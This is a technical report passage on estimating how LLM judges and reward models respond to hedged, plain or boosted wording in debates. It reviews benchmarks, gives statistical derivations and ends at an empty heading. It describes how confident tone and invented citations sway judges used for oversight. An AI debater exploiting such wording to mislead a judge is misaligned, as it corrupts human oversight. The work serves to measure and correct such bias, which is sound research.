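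The δ terms cancel, leaving every predicted probability unchanged. Every value of β_C therefore fits the verdicts equally well.

For example, argument B might have a quality of 0.4 and a confidence score of 1, with a judge whose β_C is 0.6, or it might have a quality of 1.0 with a judge that ignores confidence. Its total appeal is 1.0 either way, so it will beat any given opponent equally often in both cases. The position effect α doesn't have this problem, because the judge can see the same pair in both orders.

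Xu and colleagues confirmed the result with four open models as judges and 48 pools, which are sets of answers that the judge compared with one another. They fixed the coefficient at different values, refitted everything else and checked whether the fit got worse. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, changed by 0.0000 in all 48 pools, including those with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest pool.

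Software can still produce an estimate if the analyst adds a prior, an assumption that pulls coefficients towards zero, but the prior then determines the answer. Under this prior, quality is unrelated to the feature, so any part of an argument's appeal that varies with the feature counts as bias. In simulations, this correction helped when quality and the feature were weakly correlated and did harm when the correlation exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. On SummEval, a collection of summaries in which people rated longer ones higher, the method found 0.52 of the best summaries without the correction and 0.43 with it. The correction could do similar harm in debates if better arguments also sound more confident.

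The remedy is to write the same content in two ways. Xu and colleagues produced a terse and an elaborated version of each answer and gave both the same quality term. When the judge compares the two versions, the quality terms cancel, leaving only the effects of elaboration and position. With this design, the fit did depend on the coefficient. Moving it by up to 1 in either direction changed the log-likelihood by 10.8 with 8 pairs of answers and by 172.7 with 40.

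They also tested a safeguard that needs only a few trusted labels. It turns on the correction only if the corrected model agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected model does. With ten or more labels, it never turned on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each label count, although the data can't rule out failures in up to 6% of pools. It often left the correction off even when the feature was spurious, turning it on in only 34% of those trials with ten labels and 59% with 40.

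### Applying paired rendering to confidence

The proof applies to confidence as well as elaboration, because it requires only that each argument has a fixed score. The size of the elaboration effect doesn't carry over to confidence, though. Xu and colleagues' elaborations were clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content, so they may have raised expressed confidence too, and the study can't separate the effect of confidence from that of elaboration.

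In a debate, the analyst can rewrite one side's argument and keep the opponent's the same. Argument A could appear once with "I think the backup finished before the power cut" and once with "The backup undoubtedly finished before the power cut", with identical evidence. Suppose the hedged version wins half its debates and the firm version wins 62%. The log-odds of winning rise from 0 to about 0.49. If the two versions are two standard deviations apart on the confidence scale, β_C is about 0.24 per standard deviation.

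Keeping quality constant is harder with confidence than with elaboration. "The backup probably finished" is a weaker claim than "The backup finished", but it may also be more accurate when the evidence is incomplete, so a judge that prefers it may not be responding to tone. This is a small problem in the backup dispute, because the log shows whether the backup finished. In other debates, the analyst should vary the wording only within what the evidence supports, or have people check that both versions make equally good arguments. A plain version is also worth including, because comparing only a hedged version with a boosted one can't show whether the judge prefers plain statements to both.

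### What identifies the effect in ordinary debates

Most collections of debates have only one version of each argument, so β_C has to be estimated by comparing different arguments. Truth labels make this possible because they replace all the free quality terms with a single weight, β_Q. Two correct arguments facing wrong opponents then have the same ΔQ. If the more confident one wins more often, a higher quality term can no longer account for the difference, so it is reflected in β_C.

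β_C measures the effect of tone only if confidence is unrelated to any aspect of argument quality that the truth label doesn't capture. Suppose the real effect of tone is 0.2, but arguments that sound one standard deviation more confident also cite better evidence, which adds another 0.3. The estimate of β_C will be about 0.5. Assigning sides at random doesn't prevent this, because it controls which side is right but not how well each argument is written. Adding a rating of the evidence as a covariate helps if the rating doesn't depend on tone.

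If several models take part in the debates, the analyst can instead give each debater one strength term, as leaderboards do. β_C is then estimated from differences in confidence between arguments by the same model. A debater that always sounds equally sure contributes no such differences, and if every debater were like that, the proof by Xu and colleagues would apply again, with debaters in place of arguments. The estimate will be too high if models hedge their weaker arguments. When one model argues both sides, its strength term cancels out, so the analyst needs truth labels or another measure of argument quality.

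Human ratings can be such a measure. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a language-model judge's score as a multiple of a human score plus the effects of other features, and uses human labels to estimate both parts. The weight on a feature therefore measures how far the judge departs from people, which is what an analyst needs to bring the two into line. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, all six judges gave more weight to bold text than people did and less to length. This weight is less suitable for debates with known answers, because if people and the judge overweighted confidence equally, it would be zero and the analyst would miss the bias.

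Maia Polo and colleagues caution that their estimates describe associations, not causes, and the same is true of any β_C estimated from unaltered debates. A good compromise is to use truth labels for the whole collection and rewrite one argument in a few hundred debates. If β_C is 0.5 in the full collection and 0.2 in the rewritten pairs, much of the larger estimate probably reflects quality that the labels missed. In that case, 0.2 is the better value for removing the effect of tone, because subtracting 0.5 would also penalise debaters for arguing well.

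## What experiments show about judges' response to hedges and boosters

Several teams have added hedges or boosters to answers without changing the content and recorded how a judge's verdicts changed. Their results suggest which signs to expect for the hedge and booster weights, β_H and β_B, in a verdict regression. A judge might penalize hedges, reward boosters, or respond to tone only when two answers seem equally good, and each pattern calls for a different correction. Nearly all of these experiments use short answers to factual questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about debates.

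### Adding markers to right and wrong answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called EMBER, built with the 20 boosters and 20 hedges that language models had used most often in earlier research. GPT-4o added these markers to existing answers, using common ones more often, and the researchers corrected the few results that they found unnatural.

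In the pointwise part, the judge reads a question, a reference answer and one of 2,000 answers from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot, then decides whether that answer is correct. In the pairwise part, it reads an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response, and picks the correct one. Each response in the 823 pairs can be plain, boosted or hedged, giving nine combinations, and the judge evaluates every pair in both orders. The five judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.

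Most judges preferred plain answers to boosted ones, and boosted answers to hedged ones. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's correct answers one at a time, it accepted 92.7% of them in plain wording, 91.2% with a booster and 73.7% with a hedge. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the plain answers but only 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4o also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they contained a hedge (88.6%) than when they were plain (82.1%).

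GPT-4-turbo was an exception in this part of the benchmark. A hedge made it slightly more likely to accept GPT-4's answers, both right (from 86.5% to 88.5%) and wrong (from 8.3% to 11.5%). But on the questions from Natural Questions, one of the two sources, a hedge lowered its acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers from 84.5% to 81.0%.

In the pairwise part, all five judges followed the usual order. The table shows how often each one picked the correct response when the incorrect response was plain. The last two columns give the losses in log-odds.

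| Judge | Correct response plain | With a booster | With a hedge | Cost of booster | Cost of hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 0.33 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o, for example, has log-odds of 2.63 of picking the correct response when that response is plain and 2.02 when it contains a hedge, a drop of about 0.6. A booster lowers the log-odds by about 0.3. This effect is small but probably not due to chance, since boosters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points across 823 pairs.

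Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust, and the difference is large in percentage points. Hedges lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 30 points and GPT-4o's by only 5. In log-odds, however, the effect of hedges is still about half as large for GPT-4o as for Llama 3 8B, and the effect of boosters is nearly the same for both. Much of GPT-4o's apparent robustness comes from its high accuracy on these pairs, because the same shift in log-odds changes accuracy less when accuracy is already high. In harder debates, GPT-4o might be much easier to sway than the 5-point drop suggests.

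### Whether the effects add up

The verdict regression assumes that the effects of markers on the two responses are additive, and for GPT-4o they nearly are. A hedge on the *incorrect* response raises the log-odds of a correct verdict by 0.60, and a booster there raises them by 0.33. Each marker lowers the log-odds by almost exactly as much when it is on the correct response.

These figures also predict accuracy on the mixed pairs. If the correct response has a booster and the incorrect one a hedge, the log-odds should be about 2.63 − 0.33 + 0.60 = 2.90, or an accuracy of 94.8%, which is what EMBER found. If the correct response has the hedge and the incorrect one the booster, the predicted accuracy is 91.3%, and EMBER found 90.3%.

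A regression with separate terms for hedges and boosters would therefore describe GPT-4o's verdicts well, and both terms would have negative weights. A single confidence score would hide most of the penalty on hedges and make boosters appear to help.

Markers can also add noise without favoring either side. When both responses contained a hedge, Llama 3 8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but the changes went in both directions and its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. GPT-4o changed 2.4% of its verdicts. Counting changed verdicts therefore overstates bias, because the count includes some of this noise.

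EMBER's pairs always contain one right and one wrong response, which makes them easier than many real comparisons. Lee and colleagues therefore had Llama 3 70B compare ordinary outputs from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, where both, one or neither might be right. It preferred GPT-4o's output 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's output, this fell to 22.8%, a drop of 1.57 in log-odds. The same judge's drop on EMBER's pairs was smaller, at 1.10.

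That difference could mean that tone matters more when two responses are close in quality. It could also be a side effect of averaging, because when a collection mixes very easy pairs with hard ones, the overall log-odds change less than they do among pairs of equal difficulty.

### How natural the markers sound

About a fifth of EMBER's hedged answers contain "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely". The first two sound like refusals, and the third can sound like a denial of the answer it accompanies. A judge that marks such an answer as incorrect may be responding to a contradiction instead of a lack of confidence. Judges might penalize an answer much less for "probably" or "I think", the kind of hedge in argument A of the backup dispute.

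The small penalty on boosters may be partly a penalty on bad writing, because some of the boosters are clumsy. One sample response reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and other answers contain labels such as "Confidence level: high". Judges could respond better to a debater who writes "The power cut undoubtedly interrupted the backup".

Lee and colleagues also tried two changes to the judge's prompt: a warning that the markers might be deceptive and a request to reason step by step. Both made the judges more robust, but neither removed the effect.

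### People with and without the answer

Hedges and boosters barely changed the accuracy of human judges in EMBER. Nine people, three for each wording, each judged 100 answers against the reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. With 300 judgments per wording, the test could have missed a difference of up to about 5 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of answers fell by about 10 points when the answers contained hedges, so people were probably less affected by hedges than the model was.

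These people, however, were shown the right answer and only had to compare it with the one they were judging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 25 participants who could not check the answer. They asked about the capitals of little-known countries and showed participants only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants then chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer later. They relied on about 90% of both boosted and plain replies, but only about 10% of hedged ones.

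This shows that people treat plain statements as confident and that a hedge has a large effect when they have nothing else to go on. It isn't evidence of bias, because looking up an answer after a hedge is sensible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites further research in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. A debate judge is in a similar position because it can't read the server log, so the near-perfect robustness of EMBER's human judges is a poor guide to how people would judge a debate.

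### A penalty that disappeared

EMBER's pointwise penalty on hedges may depend on the wording of its answers. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) found a similar penalty in a pilot study, then traced much of it to their own templates. The pilot had 80 items, based on five questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a reference answer and accepted 19 of 20 correct plain answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%).

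They read the errors and found that some hedged sentences, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misunderstand them. They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added automatic checks and expanded the test to 320 questions and 5,120 items. The gap disappeared in this final benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, where the judge accepted 99.84% of correct plain answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. Nearly all of the ten remaining errors came from problems such as the benchmark's treatment of "Luna" as a wrong answer for "Moon".

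The repaired test was very easy, so it would have missed a small penalty on harder questions. It also used gentler hedges than EMBER, mainly equivalents of "I think" and "probably". Together, the two benchmarks suggest that a judge with a reference answer can accept a mild, natural hedge but may reject an answer that sounds like a refusal.

### When both answers are right or both are wrong

The preference for unhedged answers appeared again when GPT-4o-mini compared two answers. Datta and Baitalik call the unhedged answers "assertive", but this report's term is "plain" because the answers are direct statements with no added boosters. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and each tie counts as half a win for each side in the table's log-odds.

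| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Ties | Log-odds that plain wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 | 0.13 |
| Plain wrong, hedged correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 | −6.2 |

When both answers were correct, the judge chose the plain one over the hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. But it chose a plain wrong answer over a hedged correct one only twice. Datta and Baitalik conclude that the judge puts correctness first and uses tone to break ties.

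An additive verdict regression can't reproduce all three rows. With no position effect, because the researchers randomized the order, it would be:

> log-odds that the plain answer wins = β_C + β_Q × ΔQ

Here β_C is the advantage of plain over hedged wording, and ΔQ is 0 when the answers are equally correct and −1 when only the hedged one is right. β_C must be 6.5 to match the first row and 0.13 to match the second. The best single value for both rows is about 1.2, which predicts that the plain answer wins 77% of the time in each. The actual figures are 99.8% and 53%.

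The treatment of ties doesn't explain the conflict. When both answers are wrong, the plain answer wins 116 of 146 non-tied pairs, a log-odds of about 1.35. At that rate, it would have lost about 260 of the non-tied pairs in the first row, but it lost none.

A judge with β_C = 6.5 and β_Q = 12.7 would produce the first and third rows exactly, because correctness outweighs tone. These rows therefore need no separate tie-breaking rule, even though they look the most like tie-breaking. The same weights don't explain the pairs of wrong answers. Two wrong answers are also equally good, but the judge usually called them a tie instead of choosing the plain one.

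One possible explanation is that the judge compares each answer with a reference. If the reference is "Paris", then "The answer is Paris" resembles it more closely than "I think it is probably Paris". A wrong answer doesn't match the reference whether or not it is hedged. Datta and Baitalik acknowledge that plain answers may simply fit the expected format of a short factual answer. A debate judge has no reference to compare with, so neither 6.5 nor 0.13 is a sensible estimate of how much a hedge would hurt an argument in a debate.

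The 6.5 figure is also very imprecise because it depends entirely on four ties, all in Hindi. The 1,280 pairs reuse 320 questions and a few templates, and one judge evaluated them all with one prompt. The experiment does seem to establish the narrower finding that GPT-4o-mini could recognize a hedged answer as correct and still rank it below a plain one nearly every time.

### Reward models

A reward model is effectively a pointwise judge. It scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use those scores to train other models. Several studies have tested how such judges respond to confident wording.

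Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that collected human feedback, on 183 questions and replies with 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The order is the same as in EMBER, with a larger gap between plain and boosted replies than between boosted and hedged ones. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores predicts the log-odds that people prefer the first response. On that scale, boosters lower the score by 3.2 and hedges by 5.9, far more than for any judge in EMBER, though the scores may exaggerate how strongly people prefer one reply to another.

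The researchers then looked for the source of this pattern in four human preference datasets used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters showed no preference for them. But the responses differed in content as well as tone, and writers may hedge when their answers are poor.

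Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence stated in numbers rather than words. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of a response and compared it with the same response followed by a low number. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the high number, whether or not people had preferred the original response. The models may have been rewarding high confidence or penalizing low confidence, because the researchers didn't compare either version with one that had no number.

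The models in these tests are now outdated, but more recent ones also penalize hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the same OpenAssistant model and one at the top of a leading benchmark. They compared answers introduced by "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

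The last result is the clearest sign of a fault. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. By this ranking, hedging should raise a wrong answer's score, but the models gave hedged answers lower scores whether they were right or wrong. The researchers reduced this bias by finding and removing the direction in a model's activations that separates hedged from plain answers. In a separate test, they added labels of low, medium or high confidence to answers. They compared the labeled answers only with one another, so the study can't show whether reward models score boosted answers higher than plain ones.

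### Making a summary sound more assertive

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, provide the best evidence that boosting can help. They had five small open models judge pairs of summaries with the same content, then rewrote one summary in each pair in a more assertive tone. The share of verdicts for that summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. From an even split, that would be a gain of about 0.16 to 0.45 in log-odds.

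This result has the opposite sign to EMBER's, possibly because of the method. Rewriting a whole summary can produce smoother prose than inserting "I am certain" into a sentence. It may also remove existing hedges, which would explain part of the gain. The measure also counts only movement towards the assertive summary and records movement away from it as zero, so chance alone could produce some positive values. All five judges moved by at least 4 points, which makes pure chance less likely, but the study has no confidence intervals.

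When the judge was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the shift grew to between 8 and 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that the judge gave assertive wording extra credit on criteria such as fluency. Asking for reasons doesn't necessarily make a judge give more weight to substance, although step-by-step reasoning did help in EMBER.

A stricter procedure almost removed the effect, reducing the shift to between 0 and 2 points. The judges first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could not change. This procedure also led them to call most equivalent summaries a tie, which left fewer verdicts for tone to change. Ties were nearly as common with the criteria prompt, however, so they can't fully explain the smaller shift. The procedure is worth trying in debates,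 but there the judge has to pick a winner even when the two sides are close.

### Judges released in 2026

Most of these judges are old or small. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 500 questions about common misconceptions. A language model rewrote each wrong answer with boosters and was supposed to add hedges to the correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Gemma 4 and 92.4% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

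Without a comparison with plain answers, these figures don't show how much the wording mattered, only the most it could have lowered accuracy. If every model would have been perfect on plain answers, the wording lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 7 or 8 points for the other two models. These limits apply only to questions like these, whose answers a strong model probably knows already. A judge that can't tell who is right might rely on tone much more.

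It is also unclear how many of the "hedged" correct answers contain a hedge. The one in the paper's example states plainly that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. If many of the correct answers contain no hedge, the test partly compares plain answers with boosted ones.

Warning the judge about overconfident wording raised accuracy to 96.4% for Gemma 4 and 96.0% for gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that tone had caused some of their errors, but the warning may instead have made them favor hedged answers. That would also raise accuracy, because the answer meant to sound unsure was always correct. Distinguishing the two explanations would require pairs in which the confident answer is correct.

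Fake citations misled the judges more than boosters did. When the wrong answers cited invented studies, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time and Gemma 4 only 51.0%. At least some of the correct answers in that test were also hedged, so the results mix the effects of fake citations and hedging. A debater who invents a source may still gain much more than one who only writes "undoubtedly", and a confidence score will not adjust for that advantage.

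*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 judges and reward models for 12 biases, including assertiveness. It defines assertiveness bias as a preference for strong confidence over hedging, but its example compares a boosted answer with a plain one. A single score for the bias can't show which of these comparisons a judge gets wrong. The paper also measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the wording was changed. This excludes errors the judge was already making, but it counts random changes of verdict as bias. In EMBER, for example, GPT-4o changed 1.3% of its verdicts from right to wrong when *both* responses contained hedges, and almost as many from wrong to right.

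### Evidence from debates

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) studies a setting closer to the one in this report. One debater explains the correct answer to a question in a neutral tone, while the other defends a false answer forcefully, using emotional language and expressing no doubt. A judge reads both arguments once, picks one and rates its own confidence. The same model plays all three roles. The study tested five open models with arguments of 30 to 300 words.

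The judges sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most did so least at about 90 to 120 words, after which the models' results diverged. But the study can't show that a confident tone was responsible, because the false side always had the confident tone and the emotional language, and the true side never did. In the verdict regression, the log-odds of a correct verdict would be:

> β_Q − β_C

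A judge with β_Q = 2 and β_C = 1 picks the right answer 73% of the time, and so does a judge with β_Q = 1 that ignores tone (β_C = 0). More debates of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two judges, because they would all measure only the difference β_Q − β_C. The researchers would need neutral arguments for false answers and forceful arguments for true ones. They would also have to vary emotion separately from certainty.

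The detective debates of Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues avoid the first problem, because the true side sometimes had the rhetorical push. The researchers rewrote only the arguments and rebuttals of the side with the push. The overall shift was 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so human judges respond to rhetoric even when they read both sides.

Jargon is the closest of the study's four pushes to a confident tone, since it makes an argument sound expert without adding evidence. It shifted verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, but neither this estimate nor the separate ones for the other three pushes were statistically significant. Only about five judges evaluated each dialogue with a push. The study therefore supports a general effect of rhetoric in debates but provides little evidence about any one technique.

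No published debate experiment appears to have varied hedges and boosters while keeping the evidence the same. The existing design would need little change to test this. The researchers could replace the instructions for jargon with instructions to hedge or boost the claims, and have people check that the evidence stayed the same.

### Penalty, reward or tie-breaker

The best-supported finding is that judges penalize hedging. The penalty appears for all five judges on EMBER's pairs, in PolyJudge-Uncertain when both answers are correct, and in all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. Its size varies greatly with the judge, the hedge and the task, and it can disappear when a judge checks a single answer against a reference.

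There is much less evidence that judges reward boosters. Boosted answers often beat hedged ones, but they lost to plain ones in EMBER and the older reward-model test. Only the results for rewritten summaries suggest a reward for boosters. The evidence therefore supports expecting a negative β_H but leaves the sign of β_B open, so adding "undoubtedly" to a plain claim may not help a debater.

The tie-breaker claim is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one small judge that had a reference answer. A verdict regression already allows tone to change more verdicts in close debates than in lopsided ones. If tone were a tie-breaker, the regression's weight on tone would also be larger in close debates. An analyst can test this by having people who haven't seen the verdicts rate how evenly matched the arguments are, then adding the product of this rating and ΔH to the regression. If the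 new term's coefficient is close to zero, the simpler regression is good enough.

Rewriting one side of a debate in hedged, plain and boosted versions would test all three claims together. Suppose the debates are close and each version appears in a separate set of debates. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6, the size of GPT-4o's penalty on hedges, would require about 175 debates per version. Detecting an effect of 0.3, like its penalty on boosters, would require about 700. Using the same debates for all three versions should reduce these numbers, because differences between debates would no longer obscure the effect of the wording.

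## How measurement error leaves part of the confidence bias in place

Experimenters who write hedged and boosted versions of an argument know which version sounds more confident. In ordinary debates, the verdict regression uses a confidence score instead, and every score contains errors. Adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of the effect of confidence. The rest, called the residual confidence bias, stays in the regression's other weights and in the adjusted verdicts.

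Other fields have the same problem. In *Text and Causal Inference*, Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) reviewed studies that use word counts, word lists or classifiers to measure a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. They list the error in these measurements as an open problem.

### Deriving the bias in a linear regression

Suppose the judge reports how likely side A is to be right. The analyst can then convert each answer to log-odds and use ordinary linear regression, which makes the algebra exact. Let Y be those log-odds, Q the difference in quality between the two sides, and C the difference in how confident they sound to readers on average. Q and C each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. (This is not the correlation between the two sides' scores, which had the same letter earlier.) Leaving out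 the position effect, the judge follows this rule:

> Y = β_Q × Q + β_C × C + random variation

If the analyst leaves confidence out of the regression, the estimated weight on quality includes part of the effect of confidence. When Q is one unit higher, C is higher by r on average, so the estimate is β_Q + β_C × r. With β_Q = 0.8, β_C = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the estimate is 1.0, and the judge appears better at recognizing good arguments than it is.

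Adding C to the regression would fix this, but the analyst has only the score W = C + U, where U is noise unrelated to anything else. Among debates with the same Q, the variance of C is 1 − r² and the variance of W is 1 − r² + var U. The share of W's remaining variance that reflects real confidence is therefore:

> λ = (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + var U)

Quality alone predicts a confidence difference of r × Q. If the score is higher than that, the best guess of C rises by only λ times the excess:

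> best guess of C = r × Q + λ × (W − r × Q) = r × (1 − λ) × Q + λ × W

Replacing C with this guess in the judge's rule gives the weights that the regression will find:

> weight on W = β_C × λ
>
> weight on Q = β_Q + β_C × r × (1 − λ)

Measurement error makes the score's weight too small. The bias in the weight on quality falls from β_C × r to β_C × r × (1 − λ), so a fraction 1 − λ of the original bias remains.

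Measurement error in confidence also biases the weights on length and formatting. *mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for linear regression. The weight on each accurately measured covariate shifts by β_C times the weight that covariate would have in predicting true confidence from the score and the other covariates. If confident debaters use more bold type, some of the effect of confidence will appear as an effect of bold type, even though the analyst counted the bold type perfectly.

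### How much bias remains

Take a reliability of 0.6, as in the earlier example of subtracting one side's score from the other's. Since C has a variance of 1, the reliability of W is 1 / (1 + var U), so var U is 0.667. With r = 0.4:

> λ = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.667) = 0.56

The bias in the weight on quality falls from 0.40β_C to 0.18β_C, so 44% of it remains. In the example with β_Q = 0.8 and β_C = 0.5, the estimated weight on quality falls from 1.0 to 0.89.

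The table gives the share of the bias that remains for other values.

| Reliability of the score difference | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 67% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 44% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 23% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 12% | 18% |

For r = 0, these figures describe only the shortfall in the score's own weight, because the weight on quality has no bias to correct. The remaining share grows with r because quality already predicts more of the real variation in confidence, which leaves less for the score to explain while its noise stays the same. A confidence score therefore removes the smallest share of the bias in debates where confidence and quality are hard to separate, which is where the analyst most needs the correction.

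The direction of the bias depends on the sign of r. If debaters on the wrong side bluster, r might be −0.4. The estimated weight on quality would then be 0.6 without the score and 0.71 with it, both below the true 0.8. In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) showed bias in both directions by adding artificial noise to the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. Noise in one confounder lowered the estimated effect of blood pressure on cardiovascular events, while noise in another raised it.

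The score's own weight also depends on its units. The earlier advice was to divide the measured difference by its standard deviation, which noise has inflated. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) shows that this rescaling makes the weight shrink less. In the example, the weight is 56% of β_C on the original scale but 72% after rescaling. The larger number doesn't mean the adjustment worked better, because the bias in the weight on quality is the same either way.

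All this assumes that the analyst measures quality without error. That is reasonable when the questions have known answers, but ratings of quality will be noisy. If the ratings too have a reliability of 0.6, a judge with β_Q = 0.8 that ignores tone will appear to give confidence a weight of about 0.08, because the confidence score captures some of the quality that the ratings miss.

### Why more debates do not help

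Suppose the standard error of the weight on quality is 0.1 with 400 debates. The 95% interval would typically run from about 0.69 to 1.09, which includes the true value of 0.8. With 10,000 debates, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. It is still centered on 0.89, and only about one such interval in a hundred would include 0.8.

Simulations in *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) show the same thing for scores that a model produces from text. The true coefficient was −2. At the lowest noise level, ordinary regression had a typical error of 0.177 with 5,000 documents, 0.168 with 20,000 and 0.173 with 50,000. Larger samples reduced the random scatter, but the total error barely changed because most of it was already bias.

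A large sample can make a false conclusion more likely. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) use the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days and adjusted for people's ratings of the heat, with a reliability of 0.4, instead of the recorded temperature. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations. In other calculations with a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 9% with 300 observations and correlations of 0.4, but 25% with 30,000 observations and weaker correlations of 0.2.

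A debate experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a judge can't recognize good arguments at all (β_Q = 0) but favors confident ones, and the better side tends to sound more confident. Even after the analyst adjusts for confidence, the estimated weight on quality will be about 0.09. With 400 debates, that estimate will usually look like chance, but with 10,000 the analyst will almost certainly conclude that the judge rewards quality.

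Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives are most common at moderate reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to the assumption that the confounder and the supposed cause are equally unreliable. When only the confounder contains noise, the leftover bias falls steadily as its reliability rises. So if the truth labels are accurate and the confidence score's errors are purely random, a mediocre score leaves less bias than a very poor one, and improving it further always reduces the bias.

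A more flexible regression doesn't remove the bias. It can learn any relationship between the confidence score and the verdicts, but it can't recover information that the score doesn't contain. Song and Hong (2026), in *Measurement Error and Nonlinear Confounding*, tested a method that uses machine learning to estimate how the confounder affects the other variables. In one set of simulations, the true effect was 0.30, and leaving out the confounder would have biased the estimate by 0.20. Their formula predicts that adjusting for a measure with a reliability of 0.63 leaves a bias of about 0.085, a little over 40% of the original. The simulated biases with 1,000 observations were slightly larger.

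### What happens to adjusted verdicts

An analyst may also want to adjust the verdicts themselves, for example to rank debaters by how they would have done if tone hadn't mattered. Subtracting the fitted effect of the score from the judge's log-odds gives:

> Y − β_C × λ × W = β_Q × Q + β_C × (1 − λ) × C − β_C × λ × U + random variation

The adjusted verdict still contains 44% of the judge's response to true confidence. It also contains a new error term, because the analyst subtracted part of the score's measurement error along with the true confidence.

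If two sides of a debate are equally good but side A sounds one standard deviation more confident, then with β_C = 0.5, side A's log-odds of winning are 0.5, or a 62% chance. The chance should be 50%, but even when the confidence score W is exactly right, the adjustment only lowers the log-odds to 0.22, or about 56%. The noise in W has a standard deviation of 0.82. If W is too high by that amount, side A's adjusted chance is very close to 50%, and if W is too low by that amount, the chance is 61%. Because of this random noise, debaters who sound equally confident get different corrections.

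The adjustment can also penalize a debater for confidence it never expressed. If the two sides sound equally sure but the score is 0.82 too high for side A, it lowers side A's chance from 50% to 44%.

Even if the true β_C were known, subtracting the full β_C × W would remove the judge's response to real confidence but add more measurement noise to the log-odds. Before any adjustment, the part of the log-odds due to tone has a standard deviation of 0.50. Subtracting the fitted effect reduces the unwanted variation, including noise, to 0.32, while subtracting the full effect reduces it only to 0.41. The fitted correction is therefore better for individual verdicts, though neither is accurate enough to overturn a close one. The full correction is better for a debater's average over many debates, where random errors mostly cancel.

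### When the score also measures quality

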